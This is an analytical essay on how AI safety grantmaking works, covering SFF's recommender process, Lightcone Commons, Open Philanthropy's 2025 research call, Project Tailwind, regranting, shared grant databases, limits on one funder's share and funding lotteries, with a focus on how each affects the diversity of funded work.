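The S-process depends on recommenders having time to form opinions, and in 2026 they did not have enough. One recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund had told them to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score them from 0 to 4, all in an hour, which allows about 20 seconds per application. The recommender believed they had not read a single application in full, and said that colleagues often relied on AI summaries.

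The head of the organisation that runs SFF replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but needed to form opinions on only 50. The recommenders also divided the closer reading among themselves. Even so, spending the official 30 hours on 50 proposals would allow 36 minutes each and leave no time for meetings or skimming. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the official hours and thought the 2026 process was "clearly breaking down", though he still views SFF favourably.

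Lack of time can make the recommenders' errors more alike. If an AI summary leaves out the best part of an application, everyone who reads only the summary will miss it, and the donor will see what looks like several independent judgements against the project. The critic also thought that recommenders paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures would fund a project anyway, because the software didn't highlight this. The critic still guessed that SFF's grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

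Habryka designed Lightcone Commons partly to fix these problems. It uses the same basic method but plans a round every three months rather than one a year like SFF, and its evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. Funders who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so the project gets $150,000. If they had acted separately, the project might have got $250,000, or nothing if each had waited for the other.

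When evaluators specialise, an application that falls outside every speciality may get no careful reading. At Lightcone Commons, a screening team first reads every application and rates it from one to five stars. This is a sensible way to save time, but all the evaluators see the same ratings before they form their own opinions. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which rewards them for winning funders' trust. That should encourage careful work, but it could also encourage them to recommend what funders already like.

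### Calls for proposals

Funders use calls for proposals to tell researchers what work they want to fund before anyone applies. A call can direct researchers to neglected questions, concentrate them on the funder's own list of topics, or do both.

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for research in 21 technical areas. It marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, and that all the approaches under discussion might prove insufficient for superintelligence. Yet it set a higher bar for proposals for new approaches than for proposals to study jailbreaks. This is defensible because bold plans are easy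 to write and hard to judge, but if every funder reasons this way, nobody will pay for the first year of an unfamiliar agenda.

Elsewhere in the same call, Open Philanthropy tried to reduce crowding by asking for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach to finding features inside models. A funder that sees many proposals can notice this crowding sooner than most researchers.

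The list's effect on variety depends on how many applicants are undecided. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have firm plans, spread evenly over the 21 areas, and the other 40 spread themselves evenly over the eight favourites, as the funder asked. The effective number of areas falls from 21 to 16.7, a fairly mild narrowing. The narrowing would become severe if the funder then rejected most proposals outside its favourites.

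Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind addresses a shortage of promising applications. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance and policy team, argued in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) that funders receive none for most of the activities they would like to support. Publishing a list of topics won't help much if nobody is ready to apply, so the project searches for founders. According to *About Project Tailwind*, the search includes talent scouts and a reward for successful referrals.

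| | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Project Tailwind |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | Research projects, groups and institutes | New organisations, or new teams in existing ones |
| Usual size of grant | $50,000 to $5m | $200,000 to more than $200m |
| What is on the list | 21 research areas | Initiatives that a grantmaker has endorsed |
| Ideas off the list | Eligible, with lower priority | Welcome |
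| Reply to a first submission | Within two weeks, as a target | Not guaranteed |

Tailwind is more open to ideas the funder hasn't thought of than the earlier call was. But its list records what grantmakers want, and Coefficient Giving warns in *Build something important* that other people may already be working on a listed problem. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it advises founders to talk to those people first and says that some founders would do better to start a team inside an existing organisation. This is a low-effort way to prevent duplication if founders follow the advice. Coefficient Giving also automatically filters out submissions that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, so an unusual idea with a less obvious link to catastrophe may never reach a grantmaker.

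Coefficient Giving has also made approval easier. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. For example, if each person independently approves 70% of good projects and 30% of harmful ones, reducing the required approvals from three to two would raise the chance of funding a good project from 34% to 49%, and a harmful one from 3% to 9%. Fewer approvals should especially help unusual projects, because each additional approver might reject them as too strange.

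### Regranting and pooled funds

In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets and lets each decide alone which projects to fund. This takes less of the donor's attention and uses what the regrantors know about people and projects near them. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund's regrantors make independent decisions in public and can send money within days. Regranting suits small projects best, since a regrantor with $50,000 can fund a summer's research but not a new laboratory.

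Regrantors' independence depends partly on how they get their next budget. Lightcone Commons lets funders give chosen people money to grant immediately. If one of these grantors gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the grantor's budget. This gets money to projects quickly and rewards good judgement. But a grantor who backs projects that the round's evaluators dislike may run out of money, so grantors have a reason to predict the evaluators' opinions instead of relying on their own judgement. A donor who wants variety should sometimes renew a grantor's budget even when the evaluators disagreed with the grants.

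SFF has had a similar problem with its "speculation grants", a quick source of extra money that individual grantors can approve before the main round. Grantors approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. But applicants have normally needed one of the grants to be considered in the main round. Recommenders can now admit applications without one.

In a pooled fund, a few people evaluate applications on behalf of many donors. This prevents donors from waiting for one another to pay, and a small team can spend more time on each application than many busy donors could. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund uses pooled money to fill urgent gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants range from $5,000 to $200,000.

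Pools can also put money into other pools. The planned first round of Lightcone Commons had eight funders offering about $24 million, with an effective number of 4.0, compared with 2.7 for the field's philanthropy in 2026. The higher figure may overstate how independent the funders are, because Caleb Parikh leads two of the eight, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which offered about $2 million each. He is also one of the platform's evaluators, so a donor to either fund and a donor who follows his recommendations on the platform could be relying on the same person's judgement without knowing it.

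### Shared databases

Donors waste a lot of time finding out the same things. If ten donors each spend two hours checking one laboratory's staff, budget and other funders, 18 of the 20 hours are repeated work. The website grantmaking.ai tries to prevent this with a public list of funding opportunities in AI safety. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* says that the list will include current funding needs and that donors will share what they find. The site also lets applicants reach many donors at once. Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so applicants don't have to rewrite them.

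Grant databases overlap. *Announcing Trace* introduced one with more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion and named five similar lists, none of which Trace's makers considered comprehensive enough. Maintaining all six isn't necessarily duplicated work, since each is incomplete, but donors still have to search several of them.

Besides listing projects, grantmaking.ai has what *We're building grantmaking.ai* calls a "trust and signal layer", and it invites people to endorse and review applicants. Sharing opinions is riskier than sharing facts because reviewers can influence one another. One donor can check a laboratory's budget for everyone, since the figure is the same whoever looks it up. But if nine reviewers read an enthusiastic first review before writing their own, the ten endorsements may rest on little more than one investigation.

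The site could reduce this by showing the facts about a project immediately but hiding reviews from each donor until that donor has rated it. It could also ask reviewers whether they investigated the project themselves. Opening the site to the public adds less variety if most reviewers come from the same forums. For example, the blog Astral Codex Ten invited its readers to review projects for the first $1 million round. Reviews are most useful from people who know something others don't, and thezvi advises donors to use their local knowledge for the same reason.

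### Limits on one funder's share

Grantees can also try to avoid depending on one funder. Many top grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their money, and Coefficient Giving has sometimes encouraged them to find other donors by offering to match new gifts dollar for dollar.

Even without a formal match, such a limit can make an outside gift go further. If a laboratory accepts at most a share s of its budget from Good Ventures, and other donors give X, the most it can accept from Good Ventures is:

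sX / (1 − s)

A limit of one half has the same effect as a dollar-for-dollar match, while under a limit of one third each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give only 50 cents more. Outside money has this effect only if the laboratory has reached its limit and can use more money, and if Good Ventures wants to give more.

Donors who treat matching funds as free money can be led to organisations that Coefficient Giving has already chosen. Suppose a donor thinks that a dollar does 1.5 units of good at a theory group and 1 unit at a laboratory that Good Ventures supports. If the donor's dollar brings another from Good Ventures, the laboratory appears to offer 2 units. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. If that would have done 0.9 units of good, the gift to the laboratory adds 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1 units, which is less than the 1.5 units from giving to the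 theory group.

Outside donors may also find it hard to stop giving. If one ends a $100,000 annual donation to the laboratory, the laboratory has to refuse $100,000 from Good Ventures as well, so it loses $200,000.

These limits become harder to meet as Coefficient Giving's grants grow. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. To keep that below half its budget, Redwood would need more than $35 million a year from other sources, about what SFF gave to the whole field in 2025. Large grantees will either have to abandon such limits or take much of the money that could have supported groups Coefficient Giving overlooked.

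### Bringing in other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which OpenAI and Microsoft also back, tries to attract a wider range of applicants. Its grants average about £450,000, so a university group could study an alignment question without giving up its other research.

A better measure of the fund's success would be how many winners had never published on alignment before and how many still work on it two years after their grants end. Counting awards by discipline would be a poor measure, because a cryptographer who has worked on AI safety for years may bring few new ideas. In Myers's study of medical grants, the effect of targeted money on winners' research did not last, which gives some reason for caution.

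Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematicians may find a respected colleague more persuasive than a government funding call. But they may also adopt his view of which questions matter, in which case they would bring only one new set of opinions to the field.

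### Lotteries and reserved money

Unlike a lottery, all of these procedures require at least one funder to like a proposal. Avin's simulation suggests using a lottery for proposals that reviewers can't judge. The partial lotteries that real funders run are weak evidence about such proposals, because most include only proposals that reviewers have already scored well.

A funder could reserve money for such proposals. In a $40 million call, a 10% reserve would pay for 20 grants of $200,000. If each grant has a 5% chance of producing an important result, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the first round will produce none, even if the scheme is working as intended. After three rounds, the chance of having no important results falls to 5%. A funder should therefore commit to several rounds at the start.

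The reserve should cover proposals that are outside the funder's list or that reviewers strongly disagree about. People should still check them for fraud and serious danger before the draw.

Funders can use chance to choose judges as well as grants, although a lottery among applications can't add variety that the applications lack. Tallinn picked SFF's recommenders for the 2021 round partly at random from a list of candidates. This lets less familiar people direct money while someone still reads the proposals, but it works only if the list includes people who disagree.
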